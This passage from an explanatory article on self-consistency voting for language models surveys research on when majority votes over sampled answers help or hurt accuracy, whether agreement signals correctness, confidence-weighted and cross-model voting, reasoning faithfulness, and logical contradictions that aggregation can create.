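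Oh and Lee's latent self-consistency avoids the extra prompt by adding six specially trained tokens to the end of each finished response. The model's internal state at those tokens serves as a numerical summary of the response. Training moves summaries closer together when their responses have the same answer and further apart when the answers differ. To choose a response, the program compares every pair of summaries and returns the response most similar to the others, giving more weight to close matches.

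On six short-answer benchmarks, latent self-consistency came within 0.3 points of an ordinary vote for all three models in the table above. Asking the model to choose an answer did worse, by 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.2 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On long answers, latent self-consistency beat asking the model to choose by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on average. Its clearer advantage is speed, since it added at most 0.9% to running time, compared with 7% to 18% for a prompt containing all the responses.

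Both methods return one of the original responses, so they can't combine correct facts from different responses. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) instead splits the responses into small pieces, groups similar pieces and builds a new answer from the groups that enough responses support. This gave more correct answers on several long-form tests than choosing a single response.

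### When the most likely answer is wrong

A vote on an obscure fact can fail even when the model has produced the right answer many times. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, drew 99 samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B. Asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, the model answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the correct author, 42 times. Drawing more samples would probably not correct the error.

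Marina and colleagues trained a small model to rank the sampled answers using each answer's share of the votes, its length, its similarity in meaning to the other answers, and two measures of the coherence of its reasoning. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the ranker was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain vote with 99. With equal numbers of samples, it was more accurate than voting by roughly four to six points. On mathematics problems it was only competitive with the alternatives. Unlike voting, the ranker has to be trained on questions with known answers.

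Voting can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it as more votes are added. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions and attribute it to a mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. One sample gives an average accuracy of 65%. Three votes give 66.2%, because accuracy rises more on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. With five votes the average drops to 65.4%, because accuracy on the easy questions has little room left to rise, and with very many votes it approaches 50%.

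In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining answers improves accuracy on questions with two possible answers, covering common sense, facts, expert knowledge and predictions of future events. They sampled 25 answers per question from each of five open models and combined them in five ways, including a plain vote and votes weighted by confidence. None consistently beat a single sampled answer. On the predictions, every method did about as well as guessing. On a small set of expert questions, accuracy was 5.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

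Wang and colleagues gained almost 18 points on GSM8K by voting, without checking any answers. So Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' argument that extra samples help in mathematics because a program can check the answers can't be the whole explanation. The gain can also come from mistakes being scattered over many different wrong answers, which lets the correct answer win the vote even when it has less than half the votes. This can't happen on a question with two possible answers, because every mistake falls on the same wrong answer.

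### How many questions does voting harm?

An average can hide what happens to individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, neither of which is a reasoning model. For each question, the gain from voting is

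gain = accuracy of a 64-sample vote − accuracy of one sample

where the accuracy of one sample is the share of samples that are right. Voting "backfires" when the gain is negative.

| Model | Questions where voting backfired | Average accuracy: one sample | Average accuracy: 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

So voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of six questions correctly, with some wrong answer more likely, and a 60% chance on each of four others. With one sample per question, average accuracy is 36%. With enough votes, accuracy approaches zero on the six questions and 100% on the four, so the average approaches 40%. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain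 was 70.

The share of questions harmed by voting mostly reflects how weak these models are on this test. A wrong vote harms a question unless the model never got it right in any sample. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions and Llama's on about 69%, not far above the shares harmed by voting. Llama's single-sample accuracy is also barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The average over all questions is more useful to someone who asks each question once and can't tell which ones are hard, and here it slightly favors voting.

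The share of questions that voting harms matters more if there is some way to decide when to vote. Bahuguna calculated that always using the best number of samples for each question, between 1 and 64, would raise accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are somewhat too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the best number and to measure accuracy. A more careful estimate for Qwen is a gain of 10 to 12 points over a single sample, compared with 2.7 points from voting.

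Bahuguna then tried to get some of this improvement without knowing the right answers. One rule drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least 75% agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote over all 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting over 64, while using 63% as many samples with Qwen and 71% as many with Llama. The rule therefore saved computation, much like adaptive stopping, but did not prevent the harm. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right only about half the time.

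Bahuguna doesn't explain why this rule fails, but its design probably contributes. The rule returns the winner of a vote whether or not the eight samples agree, so it can rarely avoid a wrong answer that is also the most likely one.

Another rule, which used the model's average uncertainty over all the tokens in four samples, also left accuracy almost unchanged. Responses averaged about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average uncertainty mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

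Measuring confidence at the answer token did not solve the problem. By the time Qwen wrote its answer letter, it almost always put nearly all the probability on one option, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. In a typical dissenting sample, the chosen letter was at least 780 million times as likely as the next option. Across the whole benchmark, right answers had high confidence slightly more often than wrong ones, but Bahuguna found no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which are the ones a program would have to choose between. Bahuguna tested only Qwen this way and did not build a voting rule from the results.

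The results may not carry over to stronger models. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, which makes a small model more likely to settle on one of them. Bahuguna tried to repeat the experiment with three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the others often ran out of tokens before answering, so it is still unclear how often voting lowers accuracy for reasoning models.

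## Is agreement among samples evidence that the answer is right?

Voting uses agreement among samples to choose an answer. Many systems also use it to decide whether to trust that answer, ask another model or pass the question to a person. This second use depends on the answers varying when the model is likely to be wrong. They may not vary if the model repeats a misconception or tends to pick a certain letter on multiple-choice questions.

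Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement indicates a right answer, using 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. For every model, votes with more agreement were right more often, but the link was weak on GPQA. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect match in order) was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

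The largest model's samples agreed most. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and the vote was wrong in 48% of those results. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of results, and its vote was wrong in 36% of those. Overall, the two models' votes were about equally accurate, so the larger model's extra agreement did not reflect extra knowledge. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known model versions and again found that the larger model's samples agreed more, although the two models were equally accurate.

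Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's voted answer stayed the same in every order on only 35% of the 48 questions.

### Self-consistent errors

The assumption that agreement indicates correctness fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took the model's greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classified a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 responses meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

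Tan and colleagues then tested programs that try to detect wrong answers. One of them, semantic entropy, relies on disagreement. It groups the samples by meaning and computes

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of samples in group *k*. If all samples mean the same thing, *H* is 0, and it grows as they spread over more groups. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5. The answers are from Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

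| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a classifier that reads a second model's internal state | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors almost by definition, because these errors have an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible, while some right answers have a dissenting sample and so look more suspicious. On SciQ, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Detectors that rely on disagreement among samples therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

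Samples can agree on a wrong answer even when they are independent. If a model has a 99% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, 15 independent samples will all give it 86% of the time. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether independent sampling accounts for the agreement seen in practice. They estimated a model's preferences on each question from some of its runs, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement in another run where the vote was wrong. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Differences among the participants' prompts may explain the rest. Once a model's preference is clear, extra samples therefore add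 little evidence that the answer is right.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Neither Ding nor Tan and colleagues studied reasoning models. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in training data and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose long reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its parameters. The experiment compares long reasoning with short, because the model still writes some steps with reasoning off. On 500 MATH problems, the 8-billion-parameter version wrote about 5,250 tokens per problem with reasoning on and 1,200 with it off.

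Althoubi drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes and from four other models, 74,944 samples in all. To measure how alike the wrong answers to a problem are, the study uses a collision index:

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of wrong samples and *n*ₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. The index is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. Suppose a model answers the baker's problem eight times. It gives the right answer, 15, twice, and the wrong answers 33 four times, 24 once and 17 once. The index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4, and the vote returns 33. If the six wrong answers had all been different, the index would be 0, and 15 would have won with two votes.

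The table gives the average index over problems with at least two wrong samples. AMC is another mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
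| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, and this consistency is better evidence of an effect than any single increase. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten rising would be 1 in 1,024. However, they are not fully independent, since all ten come from two models of one family, and only six of the increases are clearly larger than sampling error.

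Because the two modes may fail on different problems, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes had at least two wrong samples. On MATH, the 8B model had two or more wrong samples on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on, and those 25 may be unusually hard. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough problems, typically by 0.12.

Althoubi uses this concentration of errors to explain why high agreement failed to identify right answers in Bahuguna's study of voting that backfires. It can't be the full explanation, because Bahuguna's models were not reasoning models. Even with reasoning off, Qwen3's index on GPQA was above 0.6, compared with the 0.33 expected if it picked evenly among the three wrong options.

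### Why the total cost is small

If reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, voting should help less. On MATH it seems to. A vote over eight samples raised the 8B model's accuracy by 5.0 points with reasoning off and by only 1.6 with it on. But with reasoning on, a single sample was already right 94.8% of the time, so only 5.2 points were left to gain, compared with 15.6 with it off. Althoubi divides the gain by what was available:

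share captured = (*A*₈ − *A*₁) / (1 − *A*₁)

where *A*₁ is the accuracy of one sample and *A*₈ the accuracy of the vote. The result is 31% with reasoning on and 32% with it off. Averaged over all the models, with Qwen3 in each mode counted as a separate model, the share on MATH was 25% both with and without reasoning. On the other four benchmarks combined, models with reasoning captured more, 16% compared with 9%.

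Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning also leaves fewer problems where the spread of wrong answers can change the vote. When most of the eight samples are right, the vote is right however the wrong answers are spread. The spread can matter only when fewer than half are right. Turning reasoning on cut the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. These figures include problems with no right sample, which voting cannot get right. Voting may do worse on the hard problems that remain, but there are fewer of them, and Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel.

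The evidence that voting does worse on the remaining problems is weaker. When some samples, but fewer than half, were right, voting gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for models with reasoning and 14.4% for the others. There were too few such problems to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

Agreement also remained a useful signal. For the 32B model on MATH, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94 with reasoning on and 0.96 with it off. On the other benchmarks, the figures were 0.83 and 0.89. A perfect AUROC is impossible on multiple-choice questions, because agreement can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. If each of its answers was either reliably correct or a uniformly random guess, only 18% were reliably correct, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

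### Can confidence improve the vote?

Confidence-weighted voting gives each sample *i* a weight *w*ᵢ and returns the answer with the largest total:

answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · 1[*a*ᵢ = *a*]

One version of weighted voting, CISC, uses the model's own assessment of its confidence as the weight. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), CISC matched or beat plain voting with fewer samples.

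Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. Six used a single signal, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, the length of the response or the use of hedging words like "maybe", and the seventh combined all six. None beat plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five differences reached the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

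Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases. To overturn a count of five votes to three, the three samples must have more than 1.67 times the average weight of the five, and confidence signals are seldom that much higher for the minority. Where the two methods differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so a very small benefit remains possible. The meaning of a signal can also change. In the 8B model, high probability on the answer's tokens indicated a right answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on.

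*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer gains from a different signal. The method cuts off each response after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the same answer reappears. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a set of olympiad-level science problems, right answers reappeared 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. Right answers reappeared more often in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, though in one the difference was only 7 percentage points.

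In the version with the most uneven weights, an answer that reappears counts as 1. If the answer changes, the old and new answers each count as ⅛. This can rescue a right answer that most samples miss. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a share π of the samples are right. When the answer changes, both options receive the same weight, so only repeated answers affect the result. With enough samples, the right answer wins if

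π*r*꜀ > (1 − π)*r*ᵥᵥ, or π > *r*ᵥᵥ / (*r*꜀ + *r*ᵥᵥ)

where *r*꜀ and *r*ᵥᵥ are the chances that right and wrong answers reappear. With the rates above, the right answer needs just over 25% of the samples instead of 50%. The rates on a single hard question may be less favorable, because right answers reappear less often on harder problems.

This method typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to nearly match the accuracy of a very large plain vote, even counting the tokens used for rewriting. It could also reach higher accuracy. On AIME 2025 with the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, plain voting leveled off at 57.6%, while a version of prefix weighting reached 61.6%. There was little to gain when plain voting already did well. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 on the same test, plain voting leveled off at 96.7%, and prefix weighting needed more tokens to reach that accuracy.

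These results are mostly compatible with Althoubi's. The signals in that study are measured on text the model has already written, and once the model has settled on an answer, they can show as much confidence in a wrong one as in a right one. Prefix consistency tests whether the model reaches the same answer again, and each rewrite can add an answer that none of the first samples gave. Iwase and colleagues also tested several signals taken from finished responses and found that, on hard problems, these were often no better than guessing at separating right samples from wrong ones.

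The studies also measured different things. Althoubi looked for higher accuracy with the number of samples fixed at eight, whereas CISC's reported advantage includes needing fewer samples. Using confidence could reduce computation without noticeably improving accuracy, as it did in the adaptive method that accepts a single confident response.

Prefix consistency cannot correct every self-consistent error, because the model may never produce the right answer, and no weighting can select an answer that was never sampled. Iwase and colleagues measured how often answers reappear, but only on problems where the model had produced both right and wrong samples.

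### Do different models give independent votes?

Asking several models may help when one model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

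The two findings are compatible. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues' figure also includes questions that the second model got right. Tan and colleagues' questions also allowed free-form answers, which can be wrong in more ways. The 33% baseline is also too low if one wrong option is more plausible than the others, so similar training may not explain all of the extra overlap.

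Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group of models provides. Their models act as judges that choose the better of two responses. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as

*n*ₑff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent votes. The main group had ten judges, five small open models with two prompts each, and an average correlation of 0.206. This gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. The figure describes how much random error remains in the average vote, so it doesn't mean that a group of three or four judges would be equally accurate.

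The strongest models were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but their error correlation was 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger group of strong and weak models equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On a second dataset, adding five weaker models to a group of six strong ones raised the score from 67.3% to 71.3%. Independence can therefore help, but it doesn't always make up for weaker judges.

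*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) argues for voting across models. Four models from different companies each answered a problem once, without seeing one another's work, and the most common answer became the panel's answer. On AIME 2024, the panel scored 70.0%, compared with 43.3% for a vote over 32 samples from one of its members, Qwen3-235B.

Part of that gain came from adding stronger models, since the panel's score rose to about 77% without Qwen. To isolate the effect of mixing models, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from those same models, keeping average accuracy equal. Mixing added 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

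Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 among repeated samples of one model and 0.47 among models from different families. By Hossain and colleagues' formula, four votes are then equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes when they come from one model and 1.7 when they come from different families. This small difference doesn't rule out a large gain from mixing families, because the correlation measures only whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Judges choosing between two responses all give the same wrong answer when they are wrong, but models solving a mathematics problem can fail together and still give different numbers, so the right answer may win with two of the four votes.

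The type of question also affects how far a unanimous panel can be trusted:

| Benchmark | Problems where all four models agreed | Accuracy on those problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 85% | 99.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 33% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | 13% | 77% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 70% |

The panel gave a unanimous answer that was marked wrong on six GPQA questions. Liu found that two of these were grading mistakes. On each of the other four, the models had all chosen the same method or convention. For example, when asked for an enthalpy of formation, all four models gave it per mole, but the answer key gave it per gram.

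## Does voting remove contradictions or hide them?

A voting program ignores the reasoning, so sample 3 of the baker's problem, which added 6 and 9, counts as much as the two samples that solved the problem properly. If the program also shows the user one of the three winning responses at random, it has a one in three chance of showing sample 3. Unless the program reports the vote count, the user won't learn that two other samples disagreed with the winning answer.

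Voting can make contradictions between reasoning and answer rarer or more common among the winning responses, depending on their cause. If the last line is a random slip, as in sample 4, which reached 15 but answered 24, the resulting numbers usually differ from one another and lose the vote. On a question with two options, some slips match the winning answer. If 70% of samples reason to A and 30% to B, and 10% of each group then give the other option, A wins with 66% of the votes. Samples that reasoned to B account for 3 of those 66 points, so about 4.5% of the winning responses contradict themselves, compared with 10% of all responses.

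Voting can favor contradictory responses if something other than the reasoning pulls the model toward one answer. Suppose the reasoning leads to A in 40% of samples and to B in 60%, but half of the second group answer A anyway. A wins with 70% of the votes. The reasoning contradicts the answer in 43% of the winning responses, compared with 30% of all responses.

### Does faithfulness change with the number of samples?

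In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (January 2026), Deep Mehta of Adobe tested whether voting affects faithfulness. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples per problem, at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta used a form of the early-answering probe, which also asks the model to answer without reasoning. A chain counts as faithful if its answer differs from the one given without reasoning, and the faithfulness score is the share of faithful chains.

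| Model | Accuracy: 1 sample | 5 | 20 | Faithfulness: 1 sample | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model. Claude's faithfulness score, for example, more than tripled with five samples, while its accuracy fell slightly. The proposed explanation is "overthinking", meaning that Claude reconsiders correct answers when it has to produce several chains.

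This explanation can't be correct, because the samples are independent. Each chain starts from the same prompt, and when the model writes the fifth it has no access to the first four. Let *f* be the chance that a chain's answer differs from the immediate answer. The expected average over *N* chains is

(*f* + *f* + … + *f*) / *N* = *f*

for any *N*. Extra samples make the estimate more precise, but they can't move it from 0.27 to 0.89. Something else must have changed between the runs, such as the version of the model or how well the program read its answers.

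Reading errors are a plausible cause. To find an answer, the program looked for a boxed number, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a number after an equals sign at the end of a line, and otherwise took the last number in the response. Misreading either the chain's answer or the immediate answer would usually make the two differ, and the probe counts any mismatch as a sign of faithfulness. Misreading the chains' answers would also lower accuracy.

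The accuracy figures suggest that such mistakes occurred. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 78% with one sample, whereas the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.9% on GSM8K in Oh and Lee's tests. Claude's reported score of 74.3% with 20 samples is also impossible on 100 problems. The paper's own breakdown gives 74%, since Claude failed 18 of the 78 problems it had solved with one sample and solved 14 of the other 22.

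The confidence intervals are another problem. With one sample per problem, the faithfulness score is an average of 100 yes-or-no outcomes, so its 95% margin of error should be about

±1.96 × √[*f*(1 − *f*) / 100]

For Claude's score of 0.27, this gives a margin of ±0.09, but the paper reports a range of 0.23 to 0.31, or ±0.04. A margin that narrow would require nearly 500 independent outcomes. The intervals for accuracy, which also come from 100 yes-or-no outcomes, are about as wide as they should be.

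With the wider margin, the other three models' score changes are hard to distinguish from chance, since none is much above 0.10. Mehta suggests that GPT-5.2's decline from 0.540 to 0.499 may mean that voting amplifies confident but unfaithful reasoning. But the decline was not significant in the paper's own test, and the score covers all the chains, including those that lost the vote.

Voting can change which chains support the result. Suppose the model's immediate answer is A, and six of ten chains end in A while four end in B. The score, which is the share of chains whose answer differs from the immediate one, is 0.4 over all ten chains but 0 over the six in the majority. If the immediate answer had been B, the scores would have been 0.6 and 1.

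The winning chains on a question all have the same final answer, so they all score 0 or all score 1. Their average score over a benchmark is the share of questions on which the vote differs from the immediate answer. A chain that worked out the answer gets the same score as one that reached it by luck. To learn whether voting favors faithful chains, researchers would need a test that can give different results for chains with the same answer, such as the inserted-mistake probe.

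### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

People can read the reasoning behind a winning answer, so its soundness is easier to test. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators look for right answers with flawed reasoning. The annotators marked a response as flawed if it omitted an essential step or contained a logical error, a calculation error or a conceptual misunderstanding. They could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

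One method tested was a weighted vote. A reward model, trained to predict whether a solution is correct, scored each response, and the answer with the highest total score won. The annotators then read the highest-scoring response that gave this answer. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether or not the researchers gave credit for right answers reached through flawed reasoning. But the gap between the two accuracy figures remained, so extra samples produced more right answers without eliminating the flawed reasoning behind some of them.

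A plain vote has no reward model to select among the winning responses, so one picked at random would probably be flawed at least as often as one selected by a reward model. Flaws were more common on harder problems. They were also more common in responses from the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B than in those from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a far smaller model specialized in mathematics, mainly because Llama skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

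Many errors in a written solution have no bearing on its answer, however. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question once. Physicists read 174 of the solutions and language models read all of them, looking for the first false step, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, or about 16%. The researchers sorted these 24 by the role of the error:

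| Role of the false step | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Part of an abandoned line of thought, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| A side claim | 7 |
| A numerical or algebraic slip that left the answer unchanged | 7 |
| A substantive failure in the argument for the answer | 2 |

One of the last two solutions was to a problem about whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is added to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other problem was to count the values in a certain physical spectrum that lie below 14. The model's solution included the false claim that two of them must be exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

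By this measure, only about 1% of the right answers rested on a bad argument. That figure is rough because it comes from two cases, and because the reviewers knew the right answers and so may have missed subtle errors. They also did not count a missing derivation as an error, while Wang, Yang and colleagues counted skipped steps. The solutions were single samples, so the study can't show whether voting makes such cases rarer. But it suggests that, in recent models, a false step in a winning chain usually doesn't undermine the argument for the answer.

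The few serious flaws in solutions with right answers are hard to catch. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the solutions, first without the right answer and then with it. When given the answer, the models flagged a share of the wrong-answer solutions that was 30 percentage points higher. For the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be chance, so there was no sign that the answer helped.

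In a further test, seven of the checkers were told that a solution's wrong conclusion was known to be correct. They flagged these solutions 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a checker with no answer had identified the exact step where the solution first went wrong. When the checker was told that the wrong conclusion was correct, it accepted the solution in 98 of those cases. A system that treats the result of a vote as the known answer and has a model check the winning reasoning against it risks the same failure whenever the vote is wrong.

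### How voting can create a contradiction

Voting can also produce a contradiction that none of the samples contains. This can happen when a program votes separately on related questions, for example to fill in the fields of a form. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use a case from contract law, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Here three samples from a model take the place of the three judges:

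| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample 2 | yes | no | no |
| Sample 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each sample applies the rule correctly, but the majority answers violate it. They are that there was a valid contract and a breach, but that the defendant is not liable. Samples 1 and 2 form the majority on the first question and samples 1 and 3 on the second, so only sample 1 answers yes to both. Agreement is 67% on every question, so the agreement rate does not reveal the contradiction.

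List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they proved that it is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and coherent set of answers if it must accept any combination of coherent responses, treat all voters alike, and decide each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone.

Adding voters can make the contradiction more likely. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated its probability for independent voters. If each voter has a 33% chance of following each of the three patterns in the table and a 1% chance of rejecting both premises, the chance of a contradictory result is 22% with three voters, 62% with 11 and 91% with 31. In general, as voters are added, this chance approaches 100% if more than half are expected to accept each premise but fewer than half to accept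 both, and zero if more than half are expected to accept both.

Suppose there was a valid contract and a breach, and in each sample the model judges each point correctly with probability *r*, independently of the other point. It then gets both right, and so finds the defendant liable, with probability *r*². If *r* is 65%, this is only 42%, so with many samples the majority will almost certainly accept each premise but reject the conclusion. If *r* is above about 71%, *r*² exceeds one half and the contradiction disappears with enough samples. With five premises instead of two, *r* must be above about 87%. The problem therefore mainly affects questions that are hard for the model or that depend on many separate judgments. A model's judgments within one response are probably not independent, so these thresholds are only a guide.

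Numerical estimates can conflict in the same way. Dietrich and List (2026) give an example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, whose analysis also applies to combining the outputs of AI agents. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output, and each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median total is €2,900 billion.

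Every remedy gives up at least one of the conditions. The simplest is to vote on whole responses and return the most common one. If every response is coherent, the winner will be too. But the three responses in the table are all different, so the vote would be a tie, and on a long form few responses will match in every field. A more flexible rule returns the coherent set of answers with the fewest total differences from the responses, but this also produces a tie for the table.

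Another remedy is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, which makes the defendant liable. Voting only on the conclusion gives the opposite verdict. List shows that neither method is always more accurate. Voting on the premises is at least as likely to give the right verdict when both premises are true, but voting on the conclusion is at least as likely to do so when either premise is false, partly because it can be right even when most voters are wrong about a premise. A program could also require more than two-thirds of the votes on each question, which rules out contradictions here but leaves all three questions unanswered.

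These examples assume that each response is coherent, but models often contradict themselves across questions before any vote. Lin and colleagues gave 12 models sets of 20 items with dates and asked about every pair which came first. A program then arranged the items in an order that fitted the answers. The inconsistency score is the number of answers that conflicted with this order, divided by the number of pairs. Because the researchers asked about each pair in both directions, a model that always answered "before" would score 100%. The scores are upper bounds because finding the order with the fewest conflicts is computationally hard, and the program may have missed it.

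| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.7% | 61.1% | 49.6% |

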